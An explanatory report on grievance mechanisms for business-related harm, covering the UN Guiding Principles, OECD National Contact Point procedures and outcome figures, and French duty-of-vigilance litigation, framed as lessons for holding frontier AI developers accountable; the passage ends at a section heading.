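# What complaint mechanisms against multinationals teach about holding AI developers accountable

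## What is a complaint mechanism, and what counts as a remedy?

A complaint mechanism is any procedure, in or out of court, by which a person can allege that a company has done harm and ask for a response. Examples include civil courts, labour inspectorates, the complaints offices of development banks, and the hotlines that clothing brands advertise in their suppliers' factories. Official texts call these "grievance mechanisms", and the definition in the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) covers all of these examples.

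Courts often fail to provide an adequate remedy against a multinational company because the parties, money and evidence are in different countries. Suppose a mine pollutes a river that villagers drink from. The local subsidiary that holds the permit has few assets. The parent company is in another country, along with its money, its directors and the emails that would show what they knew. If the villagers sue at home, they may win against a company that cannot pay. If they sue abroad, the law may treat parent and subsidiary as separate persons, or the court may refuse to hear the case. The practical barriers listed by OHCHR (2024), the UN human rights office, include the rule that the loser pays the winner's legal costs, and proceedings that last years or, in complex cases, decades. In an earlier report to the UN Human Rights Council, the same office described remedies under national laws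 as "patchy, unpredictable, often ineffective and fragile", and cross-border cases as harder still.

Governments, lenders, companies and unions have spent fifty years building other routes around this problem.

### From guidelines to laws

In 1976 the governments of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted guidelines for multinational companies. The current text, the OECD's *Updated Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises on Responsible Business Conduct* (2023), covers human rights, the environment, corruption, tax and many other subjects, and 52 governments adhere to it. It is voluntary for companies, but the governments are bound to promote it, and each must set up an office to do so, called a National Contact Point (NCP). The procedure for bringing complaints about companies to these offices dates from 2000.

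The United Nations took longer to agree on anything. Human rights treaties bind states, and for decades nobody could settle what they meant for a business. In 2005 the Secretary-General gave the question to a special representative, the Harvard professor John Ruggie, who spent six years on research and consultation. The Human Rights Council unanimously endorsed the result, the UN Guiding Principles, in June 2011. They rest on three pillars:

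- States must protect people against human rights abuse by others, companies included.
- Companies must respect human rights, which means that they avoid infringing them and deal with the harm in which they are involved.
- Victims must have access to an effective remedy.

The pillars differ in legal force. States already owe their duty under international law, whereas the responsibility of companies is a standard of expected conduct. The Guiding Principles create no new legal obligations.

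Binding laws followed, starting in 2017, when France required its largest companies to publish and carry out plans to prevent serious harm in their corporate groups and supply chains. Other European legislatures then passed their own laws. OECD Watch, a civil society network that helps people use the voluntary OECD Guidelines, regards them as a blueprint for such laws, and much of the laws' vocabulary does come from the Guidelines.

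### The six steps of due diligence

The main idea to pass from the voluntary texts into the laws was due diligence: a company's continuing process of finding, preventing, tracking and reporting the harm it may do, and helping to repair it. The OECD, which now also applies the scheme to companies that build AI, divides it into six steps:

1. Write responsible conduct into the company's policies and management systems.
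2. Identify and assess the harm that its operations, products or services do or might do.
3. Stop, prevent or reduce that harm.
4. Track whether the measures work.
5. Tell outsiders how the company is dealing with the harm.
6. Provide a remedy, or cooperate in one, where appropriate.

The steps overlap and repeat. They address risks to people, so a company that considers only how a scandal might hurt its business has not started them. No large company can look everywhere at once, so under the Guiding Principles it should start with the most severe harms. Severity depends on how grave a harm is, how many people it reaches and whether anyone can undo it. A company that does all this can still be sued. According to the United Nations commentary, companies should not assume that due diligence will by itself absolve them of liability.

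Complaints serve two purposes in this process. They warn a company of harm it had not noticed, which is part of the second step, and they can lead to repair, which is part of the sixth. A mechanism can provide warning quite well while neglecting repair.

### Causing, contributing and being directly linked

What a company owes after a harm depends on how it was involved. A clothing retailer can illustrate this, with facts adapted from examples in the United Nations' *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012).

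If the retailer runs its own factory and leaves the workers without safety equipment, it causes the harm. It must stop the harm and make sure the workers already hurt receive a remedy.

Now suppose an independent supplier runs the factory. Shortly before delivery, the retailer changes the design but not the deadline or the price, and the supplier breaks the limits on working hours to deliver on time. Here the retailer contributes to the harm. It must stop making such late changes and take part in the remedy. It must also use its leverage to reduce whatever harm remains. Leverage is the power to make another party change its conduct, and a buyer has it mostly through its orders.

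In another version of this example, the retailer orders in good time and its contract forbids child labour, but the supplier still sends the embroidery out to children working at home. The retailer is then directly linked to the harm through its product and its supplier, but has not contributed to it. It owes the children no remedy, though it may choose to offer one. It must still use its leverage, and if it has too little, it should seek more, for instance by joining with other buyers. If it can't get enough, it should consider ending the relationship, after weighing whether that would make matters worse for the people concerned. While it stays and the abuse continues, it should be able to show what it is doing in response.

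A company that is directly linked to a harm, but did not contribute to it, therefore has no duty to provide a remedy. This gives retailers a reason to say they are only linked, and complainants a reason to dispute it. The boundary is not sharp. Even the United Nations guide words its examples cautiously, describing contribution through situations in which companies are accused of contributing, and linkage through ones in which the company "may" not have contributed.

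### Kinds of remedy

A remedy is whatever puts right a harm. OHCHR sorts remedies into five kinds that recur in international legal texts. Restitution returns people to their situation before the harm, for example by giving back a job or land they lost. Compensation pays for harm that can be valued in money, such as injury or lost wages. Rehabilitation means medical and psychological care, as well as legal and social services. Satisfaction covers apologies, memorials, public acknowledgement of the facts and sanctions against those responsible. Guarantees of non-repetition are measures to prevent the harm from recurring, such as a court injunction or a new company policy.

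A serious case usually needs several of these together, and the people harmed should have a say in which. The combination should be proportionate to the harm, end the abuse, bring people as close as possible to their earlier position, and come promptly. Good works elsewhere do not count towards it. The 2012 guide explains that human rights have no equivalent to carbon offsets. For example, a new school in one village does not remedy a poisoned well in the next.

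The Guiding Principles include fines among possible remedies, and a fine can punish a company and deter others. But the money normally goes to the state. OHCHR accepts that a fine may hold a company to account in the eyes of the public without being an effective remedy for the people the company harmed.

### The tests in Principle 31

Principle 31 of the Guiding Principles contains eight tests for a complaint mechanism outside the courts. In plain terms, the mechanism should be:

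- legitimate: the people it is meant for trust it, and neither side can interfere with the handling of a case;
- accessible: they know it exists, and cost, language, distance or fear of reprisal does not keep them away;
- predictable: they know the stages, roughly how long each will take and what they can hope to get;
- equitable: they have enough information, advice and expertise to face a company on fair terms;
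- transparent: the parties hear how their case is going, and the public can see how the mechanism performs;
- rights-compatible: the outcomes are in line with international human rights;
- a source of learning: those who run it study past complaints to improve it and prevent new harm;
- based on dialogue: those who run it consult its intended users on its design, and settle cases by talking rather than by decree.

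The test of dialogue applies only to mechanisms that companies help to run, because a company cannot credibly judge complaints against itself. The other seven apply to every mechanism outside the courts. OHCHR treats all eight as a minimum and warns operators against choosing only the tests that are easiest to pass.

A weakness of the list is that nearly all of it concerns how a mechanism treats people during the process, and only rights-compatibility bears directly on the outcome. A United Nations working group pointed out in 2017 that the Guiding Principles set criteria for mechanisms without explaining what counts as an effective remedy. OHCHR's answer is that only the people harmed can judge whether a remedy has worked, so nobody should prescribe its contents in the abstract. That is a fair point, but it still allows a mechanism to meet most of the criteria without compensating anyone.

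The history of the tests helps explain this. Angelini, in *Operational-level Grievance Mechanisms*, a teaching note on company-run procedures, traces them to guidance that Harvard's Kennedy School published in 2008. That guidance was modelled on mediation and gave affected people a share in governing the mechanism, to counterbalance the company's power. By 2011, when the school reported on pilot projects, the ultimate test of legitimacy had become whether people used the mechanism. Angelini objects that people can use a mechanism without trusting it. A worker with nowhere else to turn, for example, may well call a hotline she doesn't trust.

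### Who runs the mechanism, and whether its outcome binds

| Who runs it | Typical form | Does the outcome bind the company? |
|---|---|---|
| The state | Courts | Yes |
| The state | Regulators, labour inspectorates, specialised tribunals | Often; some can fine, suspend a licence or order compensation |
| The state | National Contact Points | No; they mediate and recommend |
| A development lender | Complaints office for projects it finances | No; the office mediates, or makes recommendations to the lender |
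| A company | Hotline or claims procedure | Only as far as the company agrees; a court can enforce a settlement drawn up as a contract |
| An industry or multi-stakeholder scheme | Complaints about members or certified firms | In part; the scheme can expel a member or withdraw its label, but seldom orders payment |
| Companies and unions jointly | Agreement with an arbitration clause | Yes, if the parties have accepted binding arbitration |

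Complaint mechanisms run outside the state tend to have either independence or the power to deliver a remedy, but not both. OHCHR's *Improving accountability and access to remedy for victims of business-related human rights* (2020), which drew on more than 100 interviews with users, operators and researchers, observed that a company's own mechanism may be well placed to deliver a remedy, since the company controls the money and the workplace, but may lack the independence that would make people trust it. A scheme run at arm's length has that trust but can deliver less. OHCHR concluded that few non-state mechanisms were doing the job intended for them, and that the remedies people got from them were "usually partial at best".

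This is partly why complainants use more than one route, sometimes at once, and why the Guiding Principles rule out using a company's own procedure to block access to the courts.

### A closed case, a changed policy, a person made whole

Figures on how well complaint mechanisms work often mix three different results. In the earlier example of the retailer with the late design changes, a seamstress might complain about unpaid overtime.

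An official may complete the procedure by receiving the complaint, holding meetings and publishing a closing statement. The retailer may also adopt a rule against late changes to orders. The seamstress may receive her back pay and, if the factory dismissed her for complaining, get her job back. None of these outcomes guarantees the others. A mechanism can close every case on time without changing how companies behave or getting workers what they are owed. A new purchasing rule may protect thousands of workers later while the woman who prompted it gets nothing, and a company can pay her quietly and carry on as before.

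A guarantee of non-repetition is a recognised kind of remedy, and a new policy can be counted as one, so an official may truthfully record that a case ended in remedy when nobody has been paid. Whether that is a success depends on what the complaint was for. A changed policy may matter most when the complaint is about a future danger, but it is not enough when someone has already been injured.

Companies' own reporting rarely shows whether their complaint mechanisms work. Angelini observes that they usually report the number of complaints received and the time taken to resolve them, which measure activity rather than results. Many companies report even less. Angelini cites a 2022 assessment of 129 companies by KnowTheChain, a project that rates firms on forced labour in their supply chains. Only 29 per cent failed to disclose a mechanism open to their suppliers' workers, but 77 per cent gave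 no evidence that it operated in practice, and 88 per cent had no evidence that workers beyond their direct suppliers could and did use one.

### Why the question reaches AI developers

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Its position resembles that of the mining company's parent. People use its models all over the world, while the decisions, the money and much of the evidence, such as test results and internal logs, stay with the developer. Other firms often build their own products on its models, and when one of those products does harm, somebody has to decide whether the developer caused it, contributed to it or is merely linked to it. Many of the developer's public commitments on severe risks are in a safety framework, a policy it writes itself that states which dangers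 it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches set thresholds. These frameworks resemble the voluntary codes of multinational companies, so fifty years of complaints against those companies may hold lessons for AI. The comparison is far from perfect. A seamstress knows which factory she works in and that it has not paid her, but someone whom a bank turns down on the advice of an AI system may not know that a model was involved, let alone whose. And no payment afterwards could put right some of the harms that safety frameworks address, such as a mass-casualty attack planned with a model's help.

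## How does a complaint to a National Contact Point work, and how often does it bring a remedy?

A complaint to a National Contact Point costs nothing to file, needs no lawyer and can concern harm almost anywhere in the world. But companies take part voluntarily and the office cannot order them to pay anything, so the complainant has very little power. In 2025 about one closed complaint in eight ended in an agreement, and in many such agreements the company promises a better policy rather than money. In a few cases, though, the company has paid the complainants.

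The OECD calls a complaint of this kind a "specific instance" and divides its handling into five stages.

| Stage | What the office does | Target time |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Agrees with any other NCPs concerned which of them will lead | 2 months |
| Initial assessment | Decides whether the complaint deserves further examination | 3 months |
| Good offices | Offers dialogue, usually mediation | About 6 months |
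| Conclusion | Publishes a final statement | 3 months |
| Follow-up | Checks whether the company did what it agreed to do, or what the office recommended | Set case by case |

If only one country is involved, the office can skip coordination, and the procedure up to the final statement should take 12 months. Otherwise, it should take 14 months.

### Who may file, and where

According to the OECD's *FAQ on the NCP Grievance Mechanism*, any individual or organisation with a legitimate interest in the matter may file a complaint. Dismissed workers, unions, campaign groups and members of parliament have done so.

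Governments address the Guidelines to companies operating "in or from" their territories, so a complaint can go to the NCP of the country where the harm occurs or to the NCP of the company's home country. The villagers beside the polluting mine could therefore complain in the parent company's country even if their own government had never adhered to the Guidelines. A quarter of the complaints that NCPs closed in 2025 were of that type. If neither country is among the 52 that adhere to the Guidelines, no NCP is available.

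Two or more NCPs could often take the same complaint. The procedures that the OECD (2023) attached to the Guidelines generally give the lead to the country where the problem arose, but in practice the NCP in the company's home country tends to lead. The OECD's *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct* (2026), the annual report on 2025, examined 15 closed complaints in which the company came from one adhering country and the harm occurred in another. The home country's NCP led in 67 per cent of them. The OECD says this is partly because parties and officials want to change due diligence policy at headquarters rather than intervene on site. That is sensible when the complaint is about policy, but when a worker wants back pay from one plant, the witnesses and payslips may be far from the officials handling the case.

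### What a complainant has to show

At the initial assessment, the office considers whether the issue is material, meaning relevant to the Guidelines, and whether "sufficient and credible information" supports it. It also considers the complainant's interest in the matter, whether the company's activities seem linked to the problem, and whether examining the complaint would serve the purposes of the Guidelines. The office can accept a complaint even if there is a lawsuit over the same facts, but it must consider whether mediation would seriously prejudice either side in court. Accepting a complaint does not mean the office has found against the company.

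This standard of proof is meant to be low. In a 2017 article, *Outcomes from OECD National Contact Point cases*, Roel Nieuwenkamp, then chair of the OECD working party on responsible business conduct, recalled that governments had agreed in 2011 on "reasonable plausibility, not full proof". He conceded that some NCPs had required too much proof.

A complaint about the Mirador mine, an open-pit copper project in the Ecuadorian Amazon, ended at this stage. The complainants raised human rights and environmental concerns with the Canadian NCP in 2013, and a year later it rejected the complaint as unsubstantiated. *Remedy Remains Rare* (Daniel, Wilde-Ramsing and colleagues, 2015), OECD Watch's review of the first 15 years of complaints, reports that the NCP never asked the complainants for more information or clarification. In December 2014, an Indigenous leader who had campaigned against the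 mine was found bound and buried in an unmarked grave. He was the third outspoken critic of the project to be killed in recent years. The review calls the circumstances of his death a mystery and does not attribute it to the complaint. OECD Watch represents organisations that file complaints, so its account of the rejection is partisan, although it sent a draft of the review to every NCP for comment.

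Offices also disagree about whether to accept complaints about harm that has not happened yet. OECD Watch's guide, *Stage one deciding whether to file*, says complainants may file before, during or after the harm, which fits the preventive purpose of due diligence. But the human rights federation FIDH notes in *Filing a complaint at the NCP* that some offices reject complaints about planned actions. Opponents of the proposed Phulbari coal mine in Bangladesh expected it to displace up to 130,000 people. The British NCP accepted part of the complaint about the mine but rejected the main allegations, which were about future effects. According to Daniel and colleagues, it did so by accepting the company's assurance that it would deal with those effects adequately.

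### Mediation, and what happens when a company stays away

Once a National Contact Point has accepted a complaint, it offers its "good offices", meaning help in resolving the dispute. If both sides consent to mediation, officials may mediate themselves or bring in an outside mediator. Officials are supposed to explain what the Guidelines require, so that the parties do not agree to less.

Either side may say publicly that a complaint exists, but neither may disclose the facts and arguments the other shared during the proceedings, even after the case ends, unless the other side consents or the material is already public. Confidentiality may encourage a company to speak frankly, but it also makes it harder for complainants to use publicity, and they have few other means of pressure. OECD Watch's *State of Remedy 2020* (2021) records that Indigenous complainants withdrew a complaint in 2020,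 partly because they thought the confidentiality rules were too strict and partly because the National Contact Point had not dealt with the security risks to their community.

The 2023 procedures count threats against relatives, threats of dismissal and inappropriate threats of legal action as reprisals. They suggest that an office keep a complainant's name confidential, let a trusted third party represent her, or contact the relevant authorities. But the office only has to act "within its capacities", which are often small.

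The OECD's *Decision of the Council on the Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises* (2025) requires a National Contact Point to publish a final statement even if the company declines mediation. The statement must describe the issues, each side's position where appropriate, and how far the parties engaged. The office should add recommendations where relevant. If national law and its own rules allow, it may also publish a determination, which is a finding on whether the company followed the Guidelines. However, FIDH reports that some offices reject complaints because the company refuses to mediate, which in effect gives the company a veto.

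A complainant who thinks an NCP got the case wrong has no real way to appeal. Some bodies, including OECD Watch, can ask the OECD's Investment Committee whether an NCP is handling cases properly or what a passage of the Guidelines means. The committee does not judge individual companies, and an NCP does not have to reopen a closed case after the committee issues a clarification.

### The figures for 2025

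In 2025 NCPs received 120 complaints, more than twice the previous record of 58, set in 2020. Individuals filed 71 per cent of them, up from 23 per cent a year earlier, while the numbers from unions and NGOs barely changed. The OECD suggests that years of publicity may have made the procedure better known. It also says that officials want help with complaints generated by AI, so AI may also have contributed to the rise by making complaints easier to write, though the OECD gives no figure for this.

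The offices closed 56 complaints in the same year. Most had been filed in earlier years, since the average concluded case took 883 days, or about 29 months. That was shorter than in 2024, but the average has been far above the target every year since at least 2017. Two cases lasted more than 66 months.

National Contact Points (NCPs) rejected 26 of the 56 complaints at the initial assessment and accepted 30. They accepted 12 of the 14 complaints from NGOs and five of the eight from unions, but only 11 of the 28 from individuals. The OECD thinks individuals may struggle to build a viable case or misunderstand what an NCP can do.

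Seven of the closed complaints ended in agreement. The success rate depends on which complaints are included in the total. The table below compares the figures with those for 2024, from the OECD's *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct in a changing landscape*.

| Agreements as a share of | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All closed complaints | 7 of 52 (13.5%) | 7 of 56 (12.5%) |
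| Accepted complaints | 7 of 30 (23%) | 7 of 30 (23%) |
| Complaints that went to mediation | 4 of 7 (57%) | 3 of 12 (25%) |

For 2025, the OECD reports that 40 per cent of the 30 accepted complaints went to mediation and that 25 per cent of those led to agreement, which makes three agreements. The year's other four agreements must have come from cases that the OECD did not count as mediated. Similarly, only four of the seven agreements in 2024 came from cases known to have gone to mediation, and in two cases the parties had settled outside the NCP process.

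The last row of the table should be read with caution because the numbers are tiny. The OECD reports a fall in the success of mediation, from 57 to 25 per cent, but the number of agreements did not change. The rate fell because more companies took part in mediation in 2025.

Among the 23 accepted cases that ended without agreement, the most common reason was that the company declined to mediate, which happened in 39 per cent of them, down from 59 per cent in 2024. In another 30 per cent, both sides took part but could not agree. National Contact Points issued determinations in seven of the 23 cases, all against the company. The OECD presents this as a rise from 12 to 30 per cent, but its report for 2024 counted five determinations, or 22 per cent, so the increase may be smaller than that.

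The offices are weakest at checking what happens afterwards. Of the cases they concluded in 2024, 16 included a plan for follow-up, but in 2025 they reported following up on their recommendations in only six. The company had carried out all the recommendations in two of these six cases and none in another two. In the last two, the office reported the parties' views without drawing a conclusion. For most recommendations, the public therefore cannot know whether the company acted.

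### The argument over "remedy remains rare"

None of these figures measures how many people received anything. An agreement may provide compensation, a new policy or only more talks, and the parties often keep its terms confidential. The OECD and civil society groups have argued for a decade over what such figures mean.

In *Remedy Remains Rare*, an OECD Watch report, Daniel and colleagues examined 250 complaints that communities, individuals and NGOs filed between 2001 and 2015. They found that very few led to any remedy, and in most of those the company only changed its policy for the future. The overwhelming majority neither ended the misconduct nor repaired the harm, and left the complainants where they were before or worse off.

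Nieuwenkamp thought this account was too pessimistic. By the OECD's count, 47 per cent of the complaints that NCPs accepted between 2011 and 2016 had led to some form of agreement. He gave several reasons why the two accounts differed.

The OECD Watch and OECD figures differ partly because they cover different complaints. OECD Watch counted complaints that NCPs had rejected, and the OECD left them out. He argued that many rejections are justified because the complainant offers too little support or the matter lies outside the Guidelines. OECD Watch also left out complaints from trade unions, which have tended to do better. A union may want an employer to recognise it or resume talks, which can be simpler to arrange than repairing abuse far down a supply chain.

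He also objects that OECD Watch defined remedy too narrowly, by looking for improvement in the lives of the people harmed. Guarantees of non-repetition are also a form of remedy, and many mediated agreements commit a company to better due diligence, which is all that some complainants ask for. A company that is merely linked to a harm owes no compensation, so the procedure has not failed when such a company pays none.

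A Swiss case fits his argument well. In April 2023 an international union federation for food and hotel workers complained about the bank Lombard Odier, an investor in the hotel operator Nagaworld. The union alleged that the operator had dismissed strikers and that some had gone to prison. After the Swiss NCP mediated, the bank signed a joint commitment on human rights with the union and agreed to join an effort to bring other investors together and press the hotel's owner on labour rights. The case ended in February 2024, within the 12-month target. The OECD's summary doesn't mention any payment to the strikers or any jobs restored, though an investor could hardly reinstate the workers itself.

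The POSCO complaints also fit OECD Watch's argument. Communities in the Indian state of Orissa had lost land to a mine and steel plant planned by the Korean company POSCO, and complainants went to three NCPs. In its *Quarterly Case Update June 2013* (2013), OECD Watch celebrated a "landmark agreement" over Dutch pension funds' investment in the project. It also welcomed a Norwegian statement that NBIM, which manages Norway's sovereign wealth fund, had violated the Guidelines and refused to cooperate. In its review two years later, OECD Watch accepted that the case had set a useful precedent for the financial industry, but concluded that it had done nothing for the people of Orissa. Under the OECD's method, the Dutch agreement still counts as a success.

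The two sides hardly disagree about compensation. Nieuwenkamp accepted that "compensation remains rare" and said that NCPs could encourage it by mediating agreements that include payment, or by recommending it where a company had caused or contributed to the harm.

His case for excluding rejected complaints is weaker. It would be sound if officials rejected only hopeless ones, but he said that some applied too high a threshold, and the Mirador complainants say they never had the chance to answer the office's doubts. Some NCPs have also rejected complaints because they thought a mediated agreement unlikely, which removes probable failures from the denominator. The rate among accepted complaints reasonably measures what happens once an office takes a case, but someone deciding whether to file needs the rate among all closed complaints, preferably those filed by people in a similar position.

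OECD Watch's later counts are of that kind, but they are small and cover only complaints from communities and civil society. It found remedy in two NGO cases concluded in 2018, according to *Report finds only two OECD Natl. Contact Point cases brought by NGOs* (2019). Of the 14 such complaints that NCPs concluded in 2020, one ended in agreement, five were rejected, seven went through the procedure without a resolution, and one was withdrawn. OECD Watch's *Analysing community and NGO-led complaints concluded in 2024* reports three agreements that NCPs facilitated that year and one that the parties reached on their own.

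That analysis also found that NCPs now accept the overwhelming majority of civil society complaints, as OECD Watch had urged for almost two decades. The dispute over rejected complaints therefore matters much less for NGOs than it did, but it matters more for individuals, who now file most complaints and whose complaints NCPs reject more often than not.

### Two companies that paid

The best-known payment came from the brewer Heineken. Its subsidiary Bralima dismissed workers at a brewery in Bukavu, in eastern Congo, between 1999 and 2003, during the war. In December 2015, 168 former employees complained to the Dutch NCP that the dismissals had been unlawful. Mediation led to an agreement in August 2017, under which the workers received an undisclosed sum. The case took about 20 months, less than the 2025 average, but the agreement came more than a decade after the dismissals.

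The other payment came from ANZ, one of Australia's largest banks. Its Cambodian subsidiary had lent money to Phnom Penh Sugar, whose plantation had displaced hundreds of families. Equitable Cambodia and Inclusive Development International complained to the Australian NCP on the families' behalf in 2014. The NCP criticised the bank's conduct in 2018, and in 2020 ANZ agreed to give the families the gross profit it had earned on the loan.

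ANZ agreed to pay even though it had not taken anybody's land and a lender in its position can argue that it is only linked to the harm. The sum depended on what the bank had earned, whereas a court awarding damages would normally start from what the families had lost.

### Two adverse determinations

The same two Cambodian and international organisations, with the Cambodian human rights group LICADHO, also filed a complaint against Bonsucro, a body that certifies sugar as sustainable and has sugar producers among its members. In March 2019 they told the British NCP that Bonsucro had failed to use its leverage over one member, the Thai producer Mitr Phol, which they accused of human rights violations in Cambodia. Good offices produced no agreement, so the NCP examined the complaint. In January 2022 it found that Bonsucro had breached the Guidelines when it readmitted Mitr Phol without proper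 human rights due diligence, but it rejected the allegation that Bonsucro lacked an effective complaint mechanism of its own.

The office next contacted the parties in September 2024, for its follow-up. In January 2025 the parties began talking again outside the NCP process, and they later told the office that they had reached an agreement on the underlying issues. By then almost six years had passed since the complaint, and three since the determination. The timing suggests that the follow-up helped restart the talks, but the OECD does not say why the parties resumed them or what they agreed.

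A determination has so far had less effect on Shein, the fast-fashion retailer. Two French members of parliament complained to the French NCP in June 2023 about working conditions, environmental damage, the treatment of consumers and the lack of due diligence in the company's supply chain. The NCP could take the case because Shein sells in France, even though the company is Chinese-Singaporean and neither China nor Singapore adheres to the Guidelines. Shein took part in mediation, which failed. In September 2025 the NCP found that Shein had not observed several provisions of the Guidelines. It recommended that the company change its business model and disclose more about its finances, and promised to follow up within six to 12 months.

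Shein disputed the analysis. The office noted that the company had made efforts to formalize its sustainability policy since the complaint arrived. It is impossible to tell whether the complaint prompted those efforts, because a company as prominent as Shein was under pressure from many sources.

### How the offices differ

The outcome of a complaint depends a good deal on which NCP receives it. Governments may organise their NCPs as they like, provided that all work equally well. The OECD calls this aim "functional equivalence", and NCPs are far from achieving it.

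In 2025 the National Contact Points together had the equivalent of 93 full-time staff, an average of 1.79 each. The smallest had a tenth of a full-time post, the largest had seven, and more than a third had one or less. A quarter of the staff were new that year, and an official who opens a case that lasts 29 months may well leave before it ends.

Staffing does not match the number of complaints, either. Portugal's NCP has more than three posts but received no complaints between 2023 and 2025. Sweden's has less than one post and received 4 per cent of all complaints in those years, while Germany's has between one and two and received 9 per cent. OECD Watch blames understaffing for the excessive length of many cases and says most NCPs lack a dedicated budget.

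NCPs vary as much in their independence. In 20 countries the NCP consists of one official, or a group from the same service, in a single ministry. In 14 it includes representatives of business, unions or civil society alongside officials, and in four it consists of experts from outside government. Most of the others draw on several ministries. Many NCPs also have advisory bodies. Counting these, business is represented in 43 NCPs, unions in 41 and civil society organisations in 33. Daniel and colleagues wanted every NCP to have an independent board with equal representation for NGOs and the other groups, because complainants doubt that a ministry can be impartial about its own country's companies. The OECD agrees that including outsiders increases confidence in an NCP, but it does not go as far as Daniel and colleagues.

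The offices differ most clearly in their willingness to say that a company broke the Guidelines. Over the three years to the end of 2025, only seven of the 52 offices issued such a determination in any case they closed. If a company refuses mediation, an office that never issues determinations can do little more than make recommendations. Determinations may also make companies more willing to settle, although an office known for issuing them may find it harder to be trusted as a mediator. A later section discusses studies of why some complaints succeed.

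The American NCP, in the State Department, is relatively cautious. It offers mediation and can make recommendations, but by long-standing policy it has not decided whether companies followed the Guidelines. It received 16 per cent of all complaints between 2023 and 2025, more than any other NCP, and has between two and three staff positions. Its caution matters beyond the United States because many multinationals have their headquarters there, and complaints about them often end up with the NCP in their home country.

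Governments have tried to improve the weaker NCPs by having NCPs review one another, which became compulsory with the 2023 update of the Guidelines. In 2025, eight NCPs reported back on 68 recommendations from these reviews. They had fully carried out 53 per cent and partly carried out another 37 per cent. They struggled with recommendations on structure and money, among others. *The 2023 Update of the OECD Guidelines Sets Stronger Standards for Companies*, written from the perspective of civil society, argues that the revised procedures suggest many improvements to NCPs but require few. If an NCP has clearly not functioned for a long time, the Investment Committee can make recommendations to its government and ask it to report back. The committee decides this by consensus, and the government concerned has a seat on it.

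### What it costs a company to refuse

The usual penalty for companies that refuse to take part in the NCP process is a critical statement on a government website. In 2014, Canada's government announced that such companies would also lose its trade support abroad, including help from embassies in dealing with foreign officials.

The first company to lose trade support was China Gold International Resources, which is based in Vancouver and runs a mine in Tibet. The Canada Tibet Committee, a campaign group, complained about the mine in 2014, and the company did not respond to the NCP's offer of good offices. The NCP announced the withdrawal of support in its final statement of April 2015. The penalty needs no new law and no finding about the mine itself, because it punishes only the refusal to talk. But its effect depends on how much a company wants from its embassy, and a Chinese-controlled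 company mining in China had little need of Canadian diplomats.

The OECD now encourages all adhering governments to consider whether a company engaged in good faith in the complaint process when deciding on trade advocacy, economic diplomacy and similar benefits. But in 2025 only about nine NCPs (17 per cent) told the officials who decide on such support, including export credits, about companies' involvement in complaints.

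Companies refused mediation less often in 2024 and 2025 than in 2023, but the OECD does not connect this with any penalty, and with so few cases a year the trend may not last. OECD Watch's *Annual analysis of community and NGO-led National Contact Point complaints* (2026) acknowledges that many complaints have contributed to remedy and changed business practices, but concludes that better procedures will not be enough. It argues that governments should first replace the voluntary standards with binding regulation.

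## What have French courts ordered under the duty of vigilance law?

Since March 2017, France has had a binding law of the kind OECD Watch asks for. French courts have so far used it mainly to make companies improve documents. They have ordered two companies, the postal group La Poste and the oil company TotalEnergies, to complete their vigilance plans. They have awarded damages once, in March 2026, when they ordered the cosmetics group Yves Rocher to pay six dismissed workers €8,000 each.

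### What the law requires

The law applies to companies with their registered office in France that have employed at least 5,000 people in France, or 10,000 worldwide, for two consecutive financial years. Both counts include subsidiaries. According to *(Beyond) cosmetic compliance*, a commentary on the blog of the legal publisher Wolters Kluwer, the government publishes no list of these companies, so civil society groups have compiled one.

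Each company must publish a vigilance plan and carry it out. The plan has to contain reasonable measures to identify risks and prevent serious harm to human rights, to health and safety, and to the environment. It must cover the company itself, the companies it controls, and the suppliers and subcontractors with which it has an established commercial relationship. The Paris Court of Justice's *Judgment delivered on 25 June 2026* (2026), the TotalEnergies ruling, quotes the five parts that every plan needs:

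1. a risk map, which identifies, analyses and ranks the risks;
2. regular checks on subsidiaries, subcontractors and suppliers, guided by the map;
3. action to reduce risks or prevent serious harm;
4. an alert mechanism through which people can report risks, set up in consultation with the unions;
5. monitoring of whether the measures work.

The list resembles the OECD's six due diligence steps but leaves out the last, remedy. People who want compensation have to bring a separate claim. The duty is also one of means, so a company that took reasonable care has not broken the law merely because harm occurred.

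### An order to improve the plan, or damages

Anyone with a legitimate interest can send a company formal notice that its plan falls short. If the company has not complied after three months, that person can ask the court to order it to do so. The court may add a periodic penalty, usually charged for each day of delay. The claimant must show a defect in the plan or in how the company carries it out, but need not show that the defect has hurt anyone. A claimant who succeeds gets a better plan but no compensation.

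To win damages, a claimant must prove that the company breached its duty of vigilance, that she suffered harm, and that the breach caused it. The fault must be the parent company's own. This helps with the obstacle that the villagers beside the polluting mine faced, because they would accuse the parent of failing to watch for risks and would not have to hold it liable for its subsidiary's acts. Such a claim requires no formal notice, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *France* (2026).

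Parliament had also included a civil fine of up to €30 million. In March 2017 the Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws before they take effect, struck down the fine but left the duties in place. It found terms such as "reasonable vigilance measures" and "human rights" too imprecise to support a punishment, according to CREDA (2017), a business law newsletter of the Paris chamber of commerce. Without the fine, enforcement depends on unions, campaign groups and injured people who are willing to sue.

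### The early cases failed on procedure

For more than four years after the first lawsuit, the courts ruled almost exclusively on who could sue, in which court, and what kind of formal notice they had to send the company first.

That first lawsuit came in October 2019, when six NGOs challenged TotalEnergies over its oil project in Uganda and Tanzania. In February 2023 the court rejected the case because the NGOs' final arguments differed too much from their formal notice of 2019, according to *French Duty of Vigilance* (2026), a case tracker by the law firm Simmons & Simmons. Companies publish a new plan every year, so claimants who updated their arguments to address the latest plan risked having their case rejected for departing from the original notice.

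Three other cases also failed on procedure. In one, Indigenous communities in Mexico said they had not been properly consulted about a wind farm planned by the electricity company EDF. Another was against the water company Suez, after contamination left the Chilean town of Osorno without water for ten days. The third was the climate case against TotalEnergies, which had already been delayed two years by a dispute over which court should hear it. Parliament settled that dispute in December 2021 by assigning all such cases to the Paris court.

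On 18 June 2024 the Paris Court of Appeal revived the EDF and climate cases but not the Suez one. It left four associations and the City of Paris in the climate case and removed the other local authorities. The EDF case, which began in October 2020, still had no ruling on its substance in March 2026.

### La Poste and SNCF

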